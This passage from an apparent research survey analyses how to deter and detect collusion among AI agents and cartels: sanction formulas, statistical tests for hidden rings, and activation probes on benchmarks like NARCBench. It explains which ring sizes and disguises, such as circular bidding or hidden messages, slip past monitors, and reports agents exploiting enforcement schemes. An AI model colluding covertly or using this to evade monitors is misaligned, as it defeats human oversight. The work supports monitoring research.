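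Population size therefore directly affects deterrence. Suppose agents' potential losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and any five agents could collude for the prize of 100 in the table, so that deterring them requires a sanction of 68. Among ten agents, the fifth-lowest loss averages about 455, far more than enough. Among 1,000 agents, it averages about 5. It falls below 68 once there are more than about 72 agents, even if the monitor, the prize and the coalition's size stay the same. The recruiters on the July message board were selecting agents with little to lose when they looked for those with little budget left.

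Shamis and colleagues examine a case in which the second-largest provider would lose half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. Suppose the largest would lose 100, equal to the whole prize, q is 5%, and the number of providers is odd. Under their formula, collusion stops being profitable once a majority takes at least 14 providers, which means at least 27 in total. If every provider stood to lose 100, a majority of five would be enough, which means nine in total.

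### How often monitors catch cartels

For human price-fixing cartels, Shamis and colleagues cite Bryant and Eckard's 1991 estimate of a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year. If members who are caught also forfeit that year's gain, the sanction on each would have to be 4.9 to 6.7 times that gain to deter them.

The estimate has selection bias because the data exclude cartels that were never discovered. Suppose, for example, that the mid-range figure of 15% applies to cartels that are eventually discovered, and that these make up half of all cartels. The average probability of detection in the first year is then 7.5%, and the required sanction rises from 5.7 to 12.3 times the gain.

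It is also unclear how to apply the figure to coalitions of other sizes. Shamis and colleagues apply 15% to a coalition of three, which implies a q of about 5.3% per member. If the same 15% described a cartel of ten, q would be only 1.6%. A single overall rate doesn't show whether larger cartels are easier to catch, which is what distinguishes the left side of the table from the right.

Shamis and colleagues' application shows how sensitive the results are. They set the sanction at $135 billion, 7.5% of the market value of a $1.8 trillion company, based on typical share price falls after data breaches. They assume that colluders could extract 6% of the value at stake before someone stopped them. With three colluders and 15% exposure, the system could then safely protect about $1.19 trillion.

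But the 6% is roughly one month's turnover in the stock market, while the 15% is a yearly rate. A steady 15% a year is about 1.3% a month, which lowers the safe value to about $92 billion. Shamis and colleagues suggest that traces left by physical tampering could make detection more likely than in an ordinary cartel, which might close part of this gap. The sanction doesn't carry over to AI agents either, because an agent has no share price to lose, although the company that deploys it may have one.

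### Coalitions that choose their own size

In the cloud model, how the customer splits the secret determines how many colluders are needed. In other settings, colluders can often choose how many take part. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models one such setting, peer review at large computer-science conferences. Reviewers bid on the submissions they would like to review, and software uses the bids to assign papers. Some authors who also review now recruit strangers on public platforms to bid on each other's papers and give them inflated scores.

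Xing and Brian assume that the chance of detection for each inflated review rises in a straight line with the number of partners, m, as d₀ + βm. A reviewer with more partners writes more inflated reviews and runs a higher risk on every one of them. The total expected sanction therefore contains a term in m², while the gain grows only in proportion to m. At some point another partner costs more than it brings in. The most profitable number of partners is

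m* = [ρ(b − c) − s − ρπd₀] / (2ρπβ),

where ρ is the chance that a bid leads to the intended assignment, b the value of receiving an inflated review, c the effort of writing a convincing one, s the cost of using up a bid, and π the sanction.

Larger rings become worthwhile when reviews take less effort to write. When the effort equals 40% of the value of an inflated review, the optimal number of partners is 4.6. It rises to 8.6 when the effort is zero because the paper's own authors draft the review. Xing and Brian argue that language models encourage larger rings even if detection and sanctions stay the same. In their simulation of 20,000 agents, the share that could sustain collusion rose from 68% when reviews were written by hand to 92% with machine assistance.

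A detector that reacts strongly to ring size can keep rings small without deterring pairs. Doubling β, the extra risk from each partner, halves the optimal number of partners from 8.6 to 4.3. The reported figures imply that β times the sanction is about 5% of b before the doubling. A reviewer with one partner and no writing effort would therefore still keep about 76% of the value of each inflated review after it, down from 81%. Similarly, in the cloud model, the pair needs the heaviest sanction.

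Stopping a pair requires detection above a threshold, which Xing and Brian put at

d* = (δb − c − s/ρ)/π,

where δ is the discount factor between submission deadlines. With their parameters, the threshold is 11.3% per inflated review. They stress that a detector twice as good as the last one changes nothing if both fall short of it. In their simulation, collusion broke down at a nominal rate of 7.9%, because a larger number of colluders raised the real chance of detection and left each of them with fewer chances of a useful assignment.

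Their tests of actual detectors give reason to doubt the straight line. They scored each detector with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector finds most colluders and raises few false alarms. A detector that looks for two reviewers bidding on each other's papers scored 0.156 against pairs. Its score fell to 0.032 when three or more colluders arranged their bids in a circle, so that no two reviewers traded favours directly. The other three detectors scored slightly higher against circles than against pairs that didn't disguise their bids, but none scored above 0.11 against circles. A larger ring can be easier or harder to find, depending on the detector and on how the ring organises itself.

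The gain per member doesn't keep growing either. In the simulated conference, colluding in a pair raised each paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points, from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 points in rings of four and then declined, partly because each paper had only three reviewers and extra partners competed for the same places. All these numbers are simulated because conferences don't release bidding data. Xing and Brian also had no measurements of the sanction or of the value of an acceptance.

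A conference can also make collusion unreliable without catching anybody. When a partner isn't assigned a colluder's paper, the colluder can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid. Colluders therefore have to decide how many such failures to tolerate before ending the partnership. Without countermeasures, a strategy that combined several forms of disguise secured the intended assignment 67% of the time, and a limit of three to five failures deterred partners from cheating while sparing most who kept the deal. When Xing and Brian made assignments partly random, the success rate fell to 31%. Colluders then had to tolerate at least 6.2 failures to avoid dropping partners who kept the deal, but no more than 5.4 to deter cheating, so no limit could do both. Honest reviewers were still matched to papers in their expertise almost as well as before, at 96.8% of the best possible score.

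### Why a result about effort does not settle the matter

One result seems to suggest that incentives need not change with scale. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) considers a system designer who chooses both the number of agents in a team and the bonus each receives per unit of measured team output. The agents dislike uncertain pay, and the measurement gets noisier as the team grows. If the team's size is fixed, the designer should respond to a noisier measurement by lowering the bonus. If the designer can also change the size, they should reduce the team instead of the bonus.

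Adjusting the team's size completely cancels the effect of noise on the best bonus if the variance of the noise grows in proportion to nᵞ, with γ above 1. The best bonus is then (γ − 1)/γ times the price of a unit of output. With γ = 2, that is half the price, however noisy the measurement. If the variance for a given team size quadruples, the designer should halve the team and leave the bonus unchanged. Ray's proof shows that this invariance holds only for noise of this form, although the abstract presents it as general. For other forms of noise, the best bonus still changes, but by less than it would in a team of fixed size.

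Agents in Ray's model choose their effort without making agreements with one another. If they did make agreements, they would work harder, because each agent's work raises everyone's bonus, and the designer would benefit up to a point. The harmful kind of collusion would be faking the measured output, which the model leaves out. The designer also sets the size of the team, whereas a covert coalition sets its own. Finally, setting a bonus slightly too low does little harm, but a sanction slightly below the threshold may not deter at all.

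The cost of supervision does carry over. In an extension of the model, a supervising agent can spend resources to make the measurement more precise. If γ = 2, the supervisor's best level of monitoring for a given bonus doubles when the team size doubles.

In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024) model a principal who sorts agents into groups and observes one joint signal from each group. The principal may leave some monitoring capacity unused if hard work need only be a possible outcome, but should use all of it and make the groups equal in size if hard work must be the only possible outcome. The same distinction applies to sanctions against coalitions. Shamis and colleagues' formula rules out an outcome in which everyone joins, while a lighter sanction relies on the agents not expecting one another to join. But *Monitoring Teams* is also a model of effort, so its advice on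 equal groups may not suit a monitor looking for a coalition whose members are in different groups.

### Who should bear the sanction

The steep fall in the required sanction at q = 5% depends on one detected member exposing the whole coalition. If the monitor can punish only the agents it catches, and the rest keep their shares, adding members does not raise any one agent's risk. With a total prize of 100, the required sanction is then 950 for a pair, 380 for five members, 190 for ten and 38 for fifty. With a prize of 50 per member, it is 950 at every size.

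A monitor that can't identify the other members of a coalition might punish everyone nearby, such as the whole team or every copy of the model. This works badly because an agent whose teammates are already colluding faces the sanction whether or not it joins them. In a coalition of ten, joining raises the tenth member's risk of being sanctioned only from 37% to 40%. The required sanction therefore goes back up to 190, the same as when the monitor punishes only those it catches, and bystanders now face it too. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem showed that cartels that punish their own members collectively have the same problem. The best argument for punishing whole teams is that it gives bystanders a reason to report, but that only helps if they can tell what their teammates are doing.

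Fining the principal avoids the need to work out which agent did what. If one company deploys all ten members and collects the prize of 100, the formula gives a fine of 149, the sum of the ten individual sanctions. A company can usually pay more than an agent can lose, and it still exists after its agents are reset. It can also add monitoring or switch the agents off. These are strong reasons to sanction principals that profit from the collusion, as sellers do from high prices.

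The case for sanctioning the principal is weaker when it is one of the victims. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions may unfairly penalise organisations for behaviour that emerged among their agents without anyone programming it. A fine could still make the organisation monitor more carefully, but it may also make it less willing to disclose what it finds. Regulators of human cartels often punish both the organisation and the individuals responsible. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian case in which two waste companies agreed to raise prices. The court fined the companies AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million. It also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing corporations for five years.

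Total losses from wrongful sanctions grow with the population, even if the sanction stays the same. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 agents, five of them collude for a prize of 100, and each innocent agent faces a 1% risk of sanction per period. This error rate raises the required sanction from 68 to about 72. About ten innocent agents are sanctioned each period and together lose roughly 720, about seven times the coalition's prize. With 10,000 agents and the same coalition, innocent agents lose about 7,200 per period. A heavy sanction is easier to justify when collusion harms outsiders much more than it benefits the colluders, or when an investigation comes before the sanction.

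### Sanctions for software

A written prohibition is the easiest measure to adopt. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that instructions in a prompt don't bind agents as institutions do, because capable systems may pursue goals other than the intended ones or exploit gaps in oversight. The paper compares a fixed written ban on collusion with enforcement that responds to public evidence while simulated markets are running. An instruction lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' two-seller test of GPT-5-mini, so such bans can work, but they provide no fallback if an agent ignores them.

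Idowu and colleagues sort sanctions by what the agent loses. The monitor can lower the agent's reward or score, including for recent steps that led to the collusion. If the agent is a language model, the monitor can reject its output and make it try again under stricter rules. The monitor can also reduce the agent's capabilities by closing communication channels, limiting how far ahead it plans, or withdrawing shared memory and tools. Finally, it can restrict the agent's participation, first by confining it to a limited environment with fewer partners, then by suspending it temporarily, and then by banning it permanently.

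A lower score deters an agent only if it cares about the score and expects to be penalized. Closing a channel or removing a tool makes collusion harder even for an agent that doesn't weigh future losses, so Becker's condition understates the value of these restrictions. Temporary restrictions are easier to reverse after a mistake, which makes them better suited to cases where the evidence is weak. As Idowu and colleagues note, all of these measures can lead agents to avoid useful cooperation because it looks suspicious.

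Idowu and colleagues suggest making sanctions more severe after repeated violations or when the evidence is stronger, but they do not tie the sanction to the number of colluders. Neither the full preprint nor the abstract for ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, contains a proposal for penalties that rise faster than in proportion, although a third-party online summary attributes such "super-linear penalties" to the paper. The table gives limited support for tying the sanction to the number of colluders. In its last column, each member's sanction rises in proportion to k, and the total across the coalition rises with k². With independent detection and a fixed prize, even the total falls, from 926 for a pair to 149 for ten members.

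Some experimental evidence supports escalating penalties after repeated violations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), Ye and Steinhardt found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement schemes to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so. Schemes that estimated each agent's reliability over time, and penalised repeated misbehaviour more heavily, resisted this exploitation in three simulated environments. Ye and Steinhardt point to the danger that agents can turn sanctions against their rivals, so heavier penalties can also be more tempting to misuse. But a reliability score requires a monitor to recognise the same agent from one violation to the next.

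Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, tested a score penalty in a simulation of two platforms, each of which used Q-learning to set one price for buyers and another for sellers. They penalised a platform whenever its price was above the market average. As they increased the penalty, collusion fell sharply and eventually almost to zero.

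The study included only two platforms to keep the computation manageable. With ten levels for each price, two platforms have 10,000 combinations of prices to learn from, and ten platforms would have 10²⁰. But the rule may also fail in a larger market, because colluders raise the average that the monitor compares them with. If k of n sellers charge $1 more than the rest, each is 1 − k/n dollars above the average. That is 80 cents when two sellers out of ten collude, 20 cents when eight do, and nothing when all ten charge the same high price. Even with two platforms, equal high prices trigger no penalty, so the rule presumably works by punishing whichever platform raises its price first. Catching a coalition that covers the whole market would require a benchmark the colluders can't move, such as costs or prices in a comparable market.

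## How fast does the search for colluders grow with the population?

The sanctions worked out so far depend on the probability of detection, which the formulas took as given. To detect collusion, a monitor has to pick a few colluders out of a mostly innocent population, and in a large population some innocent agents will look suspicious by chance. The monitor therefore needs stronger evidence as the population grows. This requirement rises slowly, but the number of places to search can rise very fast.

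### Testing every pair

Suppose a monitor scores every pair of agents on how closely their prices move together, and scales the scores so that innocent pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. About 1% of innocent pairs will score above 2.33. If the monitor flags every pair above 2.33, it has the same false-alarm rate as in the earlier example, which gave about 5,000 false flags among 1,000 agents.

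The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerable error rate by the number of tests. A monitor that accepts a 1% chance of even one false alarm among the 4,950 pairs of 100 agents can allow each pair only a 1-in-495,000 chance, which sets the threshold at 4.6 standard deviations. The last column of the table shows how many rounds of prices the monitor then needs for a 90% chance of catching a pair whose price moves have a correlation of 0.2. These calculations are illustrative and assume normally distributed scores.

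| Population n | Pairs | False alarms at 1% per pair | Line for a 1% chance of any false alarm | Rounds needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 560 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 4.6 | 850 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5,000 | 5.5 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 500,000 | 6.3 | 1,400 |

When the population grows from 10 agents to 10,000, the number of pairs grows more than a million times, but the record needed for each pair grows only two and a half times. The threshold for flagging a pair rises so little because the tail of a normal distribution thins quickly. For a large number of tests N, the threshold is close to √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm.

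Real scores often have thicker tails than that. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, searched 3,571 genes for differences between two types of leukaemia. Under standard theory, the chance of noise alone producing a result as strong as theirs was about 1 in 20,000. When they instead used a baseline made by shuffling the data 1,000 times to destroy any real signal, the chance was about 1 in 100. A monitor could likewise shuffle the order of each agent's prices separately to break up any coordination. But this also breaks up price movements that agents share for innocent reasons, such as a rise in everyone's costs, so the monitor has to remove those movements from the data first.

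Bonferroni's line is high because it guards against even a single false alarm. A procedure by Benjamini and Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags, and it lowers the line when many pairs stand out at once. In the earlier example, the five colluders among 1,000 agents form ten colluding pairs. If all ten stand out and the monitor accepts one false flag in ten on average, the line drops from 5.5 to about 4.6.

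The monitor could also test whole groups. A group of five contains ten pairs, whose weak signals add up to a stronger one. Testing all 8.3 trillion possible groups of five among 1,000 agents raises the threshold to about 7.9 standard deviations, but the combined signal would reach it after roughly 210 rounds instead of 1,100. Computing time limits how large the groups can be. A computer that checks a billion groups a second would get through the groups of five in a little over two hours, but would need more than eight million years for the groups of ten.

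### Pooling weak evidence

Monitoring each agent separately avoids having to check a rapidly growing number of pairs and groups, but some collusion leaves no trace in any single agent's record. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues more generally that securing agents one at a time cannot address some threats that arise when they interact. *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (2012) uses a representation that shows why. In each period, a shared hidden influence pushes every member of a group the same way, and each member adds some noise of its own. If the pushes average out to zero over time and the members' own noise is a little smaller than other agents', each member's record has the same average and spread as an innocent one, and a monitor learns nothing from studying it alone, however long the record. The monitor has to compare agents with one another,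 and *Detection of correlations* (2011) shows that how well this works depends on the size of the group, the strength of the correlation and what the monitor knows about which groups are possible.

*Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) reported that per-agent monitoring becomes less likely to catch any attacker as more agents coordinate. The exposure formula from the last section, 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, gives the opposite result if q, the chance of catching a given member, stays the same. Under that formula, exposure falls only if q shrinks faster than the coalition grows.

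If each colluder does leave a faint trace of its own, the monitor can pool the traces. Suppose it has one score per agent, which averages 0 for innocent agents and μ for colluders, again in standard deviations. Adding up all n scores shifts the total by k × μ, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √n. The shift therefore amounts to

k × μ / √n

standard deviations. When k is well above √n, even a very weak trace shows up in the sum. When k is well below √n, the noise of the innocent agents drowns the signal, and the monitor does better to look at the maximum and ask whether any single score is too high to be chance.

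Between these cases there may be too few colluders to move the sum, with scores too weak to stand out individually. A method called higher criticism covers this range. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and proudly reports that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed to measure how far the number of significant results departs from what chance predicts. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this from the 5% level to every significance level α up to a chosen maximum. For each level they compute

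√n × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

and then take the highest value. The monitor doesn't have to know in advance how many colluders there are or how strong their traces will be.

The next table compares the three tests for 10,000 agents, where √n is 100. Each test has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm across the whole population. The higher criticism column uses a version that Donoho and Jin often recommend, which ignores significance levels below 1/n. Simulations in their 2014 review put its alarm line at about 4. The other figures are illustrative calculations.

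| Colluders k | Average score of a colluder | Chance that the sum raises the alarm | Chance that the maximum raises the alarm | Higher criticism at its most informative level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | over 99% | 2% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 37% | 26% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 4 | 6% | over 99% | 12.2 |

In the middle row, about 5 innocent agents would score above 3.3 by chance. About 10 colluders also score that high, so the monitor finds roughly 15 agents instead of 5. The best cutoff is well above the colluders' average score, because the number of innocent agents falls faster than the number of colluders as the score rises. Higher criticism passes its alarm threshold in all three rows, but only narrowly in the first two, and the plain sum works better for the largest coalition.

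*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) found the same pattern in a different problem, deciding whether any of p possible causes affects an outcome. Under certain conditions, a sum-type test is close to the best possible if at least about √p of the causes matter. Testing each cause separately is best if no more than about the fourth root of p matter, and higher criticism is powerful whenever fewer than √p do. With 10,000 possible causes, those boundaries are 100 and 10.

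Donoho and Jin's results also show how strong a trace has to be before any test can find it. If k lies between the fourth root of n and √n, the limit is approximately

μ > √(2 log(√n / k)),

and for smaller coalitions it is √(2 log n) − √(2 log k). For a ring of ten, that gives about 1.5 standard deviations among 1,000 agents, 2.1 among 10,000 and 3.1 among a million. If the trace builds up with the square root of the length of the record, a thousandfold larger population needs records only about four times as long.

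These limits describe very large populations, and detection in practice can fall well short of them. In one case that Donoho and Jin worked out, detection should eventually succeed in theory, but even with ten billion tests the expected signal (2.29) was below the typical noise level (2.50). The simplest version of the method also assumes independent scores, and strong correlations can make it unreliable. This matters for copies of one model, whose misbehaviour can be highly correlated, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

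With pooling, the monitor also learns much less about who is guilty than about whether anyone is. In the middle row, flagging every agent above 3.3 would catch about 10 of the 100 colluders and 5 innocent agents. Those flags are enough to justify an investigation but are a poor basis for sanctions.

The monitor can also apply higher criticism to pairs of agents. In their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin simulated 1,000 variables with 500 observations each and hid a correlated group among them. They tried groups of 5, 15, 45 and 135, with correlations that fell from 0.25 in the smallest group to 0.05 in the largest, and reported satisfactory detection in all four cases. In the largest group, a typical pair scored about 1.1 standard deviations, far below the 5.5 that a Bonferroni correction requires, but there were 9,045 such pairs. Donoho and Jin also tried keeping only each variable's strongest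 correlation, which reduces 499,500 tests to 1,000. This was less powerful in every case, so reducing the evidence about pairs to one number per variable lost useful information.

### A ring hidden in a network

Counting the possible groups exaggerates the difficulty of finding a ring, because a good algorithm doesn't have to check them one by one. Computer scientists study how much faster such an algorithm can be with a puzzle called the planted clique. Someone flips a coin for each pair among 10,000 nodes to decide whether to link them, then secretly chooses k nodes and links all of them to one another, which makes them a clique. The puzzle is to tell from the finished network alone whether it contains a planted clique, and to find the members. For a monitor, the nodes would be agents, a link would be a suspicious similarity or an unexplained contact, and the clique would be a colluding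 ring.

Random networks contain cliques too, but only small ones. In a random network with a large number of nodes n, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n members, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026). For 10,000 nodes the formula gives 27, which is an overestimate, as a direct count suggests that the largest chance clique has about 21 members. A ring of 27 is therefore detectable in principle. But finding it by brute force would require checking roughly 10⁸⁰ groups, and known efficient methods need rings whose size grows in proportion to √n, which is 100 for this network.

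The easiest method is to count each node's links, as per-agent monitoring would. An innocent node has about 5,000 links, with a standard deviation of 50. Belonging to a ring of 100 adds about 50 links, or one standard deviation, which is far too little to stand out among 10,000 nodes. The count becomes useful when the ring has several hundred members, because the ring size this method needs grows in proportion to √(n log n), where n is the number of nodes.

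Counting all the links in the network is a pooled test. A ring of 300 adds about 22,000 links, more than six standard deviations, but the monitor has to know the normal rate of linking very precisely. If the true rate is 50.05% instead of 50%, an innocent network has about 25,000 more links than expected. For cases where the normal rate is unknown, *Community Detection in Random Networks* (2013) recommends looking at how much the number of links varies from node to node.

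More powerful methods use the pattern of the whole network at once. One treats the network as a large table of numbers and looks for a single strong pattern running through it, which reveals a ring of about √n. Another lets nodes pass messages to their neighbours and repeatedly update an estimate of which of them belong to the ring. It works down to about 0.61√n, or 61 members. One of Kunisky and Mao's new methods lowers this to 0.33√n, or 33, by counting small patterns of links, but its running time grows faster with the size of the network. Even slower methods go lower still. The figure of 100 is therefore only a rough guide for 10,000 nodes, and these constants are also limits for very large networks. What matters more is how the requirements grow:

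| Nodes n | Largest chance clique, 2 log₂ n | Order of size for efficient methods, √n | Order of size for counting each node's links, √(n log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 10 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 3,700 |

At 100 nodes, the smallest ring that can be found in principle is about the same size as the smallest that can be found in practice. At a million nodes, the practical minimum is about 25 times larger, so an unlimited computer could find a ring of several hundred that every fast method would miss. Nobody has proved that this gap must exist. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) states it as a hypothesis, and Kunisky and Mao note that decades of effort have produced no efficient algorithm for rings much smaller than √n.

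Knowing a few members makes the search much easier. Every member of the ring is linked to all the others, but an innocent node has only a one-in-two chance of a link to any given member. If the monitor has confirmed three members of a ring of 50, it can discard every node that isn't linked to all three. That leaves about 1,300 of the 10,000 nodes, including the other 47 members. The √n threshold falls from 100 to about 36, so the ring is now large enough to meet it. Algorithms can use the same method without inside knowledge by repeatedly guessing the first few members, but this takes computing time, and a monitor with one good informant can skip most of it.

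Colluders are harder to find in real networks than in the puzzle in some ways, and easier in others. They are harder to find because agents that work on one project form dense clusters for innocent reasons, so a clique alone doesn't prove collusion, and because colluders don't all have to be in contact with one another. They are easier to find because most agents have no reason to contact half the population. If each pair of innocent agents had a 1% chance of a link instead of 50%, the largest chance clique among 10,000 agents would have only about four members. Limiting contacts to those that a task requires might therefore help a monitor more than a better search algorithm would.

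### Rare colluders and false alarms

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when colluders are rare. UT Austin's computer security lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives an example in which 1% of network traffic is an attack and a detector correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of normal traffic. Out of 1,000 connections, it flags 9 of the 10 attacks but also 99 of the 990 normal connections, so about 92% of the alarms are false. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy.

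The proportion of agents that collude can fall simply because the population grows. Suppose five agents collude, and a monitor catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent agents. In a population of 100, about 83% of flagged agents are guilty. That falls to 31% in a population of 1,000 and 4% in a population of 10,000, even though the detector and the number of colluders haven't changed. Catching all five colluders would raise the last figure only to about 5%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit the performance of intrusion detection systems. To be right about half the agents it flags in a population of 10,000, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.045%.

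The same calculation shows how much evidence a sanction should require. By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt after the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent is guilty than if it is innocent. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) expresses American legal standards as odds of guilt: at least 1 for "preponderance of evidence", roughly 2 for "clear and convincing evidence", and roughly 10 for "beyond reasonable doubt". With five colluders among 1,000 agents, the odds start at 1 to 199, so these standards require likelihood ratios of about 200, 400 and 2,000. With five colluders among 10,000 agents, each required ratio is about ten times higher.

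The strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so if each piece is twice as likely to come from a colluder as from an innocent agent, three or four more pieces per agent are enough to meet the tenfold requirement. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait for further signals before acting. In the example with 10,000 agents, requiring a second independent flag raises the share of guilty agents among those flagged from 4% to about 80%. However, the monitor then catches four colluders instead of 4.5 on average, and it acts later, which weakens deterrence. A second flag also adds little if the detector makes the same mistake twice, for instance because an agent's legitimate job always looks like collusion.

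Chassang and Ortner point out that perfect deterrence cannot last under the legal approach, which punishes only when guilt is likely enough. If nobody colluded, every flag would be false, so the monitor would punish nobody and agents could gain by colluding again. A purely deterrent scheme avoids this by committing in advance to punish agents whenever the evidence has a high enough likelihood ratio, whatever the base rate of collusion, but it punishes more innocent agents as the population grows. Chassang and Ortner suggest that the legal approach may lead to cycles, in which weak enforcement encourages misconduct and the misconduct brings back strict enforcement.

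### Tests that honest parties pass

One way to avoid false alarms is to flag only behaviour that no honest party would choose. Chassang and Ortner describe "safe tests" for markets, which a competitive firm passes with probability approaching 1 as data accumulate, whatever its costs or the market conditions. They call a firm competitive if its price maximises its current profit given how the other firms behave.

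Suppose a seller charges $100 and wins 20% of contracts, while the data show that it would have won 50% at $98. The higher price earns more only if the seller's cost is above about $97. If no plausible cost in that industry is higher than $90, the seller is passing up profit, and competition can't explain its price. To run this test, the monitor needs market-wide data to estimate demand, but only an upper limit on the seller's cost. It can test each seller separately, so n sellers require n tests instead of about n²/2 pairwise comparisons.

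Safe tests also avoid helping cartels discipline their members, as ordinary screens can. If a sudden price cut looks suspicious to a regulator, a cartel can use the threat of a crackdown to deter members from cutting prices. A firm that leaves the cartel and competes will pass a safe test, so the cartel can't use the test as a threat. Chassang and Ortner report that screening with safe tests doesn't harm competitive industries or create new ways to sustain collusion, even when cartels adapt to it. They think failing such a test might persuade a judge to let a case proceed to discovery, where plaintiffs can obtain internal documents. For software agents, the equivalent would be giving investigators access to their logs.

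Even a "safe" test can produce more false alarms as the population grows, because its guarantee applies to each firm separately as that firm's record lengthens. If the remaining error rate is 0.1%, a monitor of 10,000 honest sellers will flag about ten, and it needs longer records to reduce that number. Honest firms can also fail the test through mistakes or wrong beliefs about their rivals, and a badly trained pricing agent could fail for the same reasons. A firm that sells below cost to gain experience would look irrational under a test based only on current profit. The test also misses some colluders, because it clears any firm whose prices have a plausible competitive explanation.

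The idea is also hard to apply outside markets. A monitor can use profit to judge whether a seller is behaving honestly, but it has no such simple measure for agents that share a research or programming task. It would have to work out the range of things an honest agent with the same task and information might reasonably do, and the wider that range, the more collusion it would miss.

For pricing software, Chassang and Ortner also propose building the yardstick into the system. A layer around each algorithm would estimate whether other prices would have earned more at the time, and override the algorithm's recommendation when they would. If these missed profits shrink towards zero for every seller, prices approach an outcome that sellers could also reach in a single round, and threats of later punishment can no longer sustain a cartel. The layers don't have to search for colluding pairs or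 groups, so their number grows only in proportion to the number of sellers. But this guarantee, too, holds only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long it would take in a realistic market.

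## How well do present detectors work, and on groups of what size?

To apply any of these tests, a monitor needs a score that separates colluding agents from honest ones. Researchers have built several detectors that produce such scores for language-model agents, and some published results are close to perfect. But most of the experiments involved only three to eight agents, and in most of them the researchers had told the colluders to collude.

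*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) started this line of research by examining models that hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. In principle, such messages can be impossible to find by reading the conversation, so most of the detectors below use other evidence, such as the models' internal state, the agents' actions, or patterns that appear only over many runs.

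### Combining activations from several agents

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that checks them for a particular pattern, and researchers had already used probes to tell when a single model was lying. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* extends the method to groups. The paper, from the Witt Lab at Oxford, introduces NARCBench, a benchmark in which four agents interact. Two agents have secret instructions to work together in the colluding runs, and all four are honest in the control runs.

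Training the probe on colluding and honest agents gives a direction d, the one along which the activations of the two groups differ most clearly. The monitor averages agent i's activations into z̄ᵢ and computes

sᵢ = z̄ᵢ · d,

which is high if the activations point in the colluders' direction. It then combines the four agents' scores into one number and declares collusion if that number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms are tolerable. The simplest way to combine the scores is to take the highest, and another is to measure the gap between the top two and the bottom two. Other methods use the activations more directly, by measuring how similar they are in each pair of agents or by feeding all four agents' activations into one classifier.

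The main measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On committee discussions similar to those in the training data, all five methods tested scored 1.00. On six new kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method scored 0.84. Scores were 0.90 to 1.00 in a blackjack game where one agent counted cards and secretly signalled to a partner.

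No method was best for every kind of collusion. Comparing pairs of agents gave a perfect score in blackjack but only 0.54 on subtler collusion, where methods based on individual scores reached 0.80 to 0.84. These results come from one model, Qwen3-32B. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports newer results for four families of open-weight models, and the strongest method for each scored 0.99 to 1.00 in blackjack. Those scores slightly overstate how well detection would work in use, because an operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work best. Reading the table talk worked much less well. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every run, including the honest ones.

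### Does the probe detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent has one. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent acts on it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that recognising the instruction explains most of the probes' success.

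Each committee consists of three, four, five, six or eight copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. The members discuss a case in public for four rounds, then vote for either the option the evidence supports or a target option the colluders want. At some point in the first three rounds, between one and seven members receive a secret brief to steer the committee towards the target. If there are at least two colluders, they also share a private channel that the monitor can't read. In 412 of 1,000 attempts, all the colluders voted for the target.

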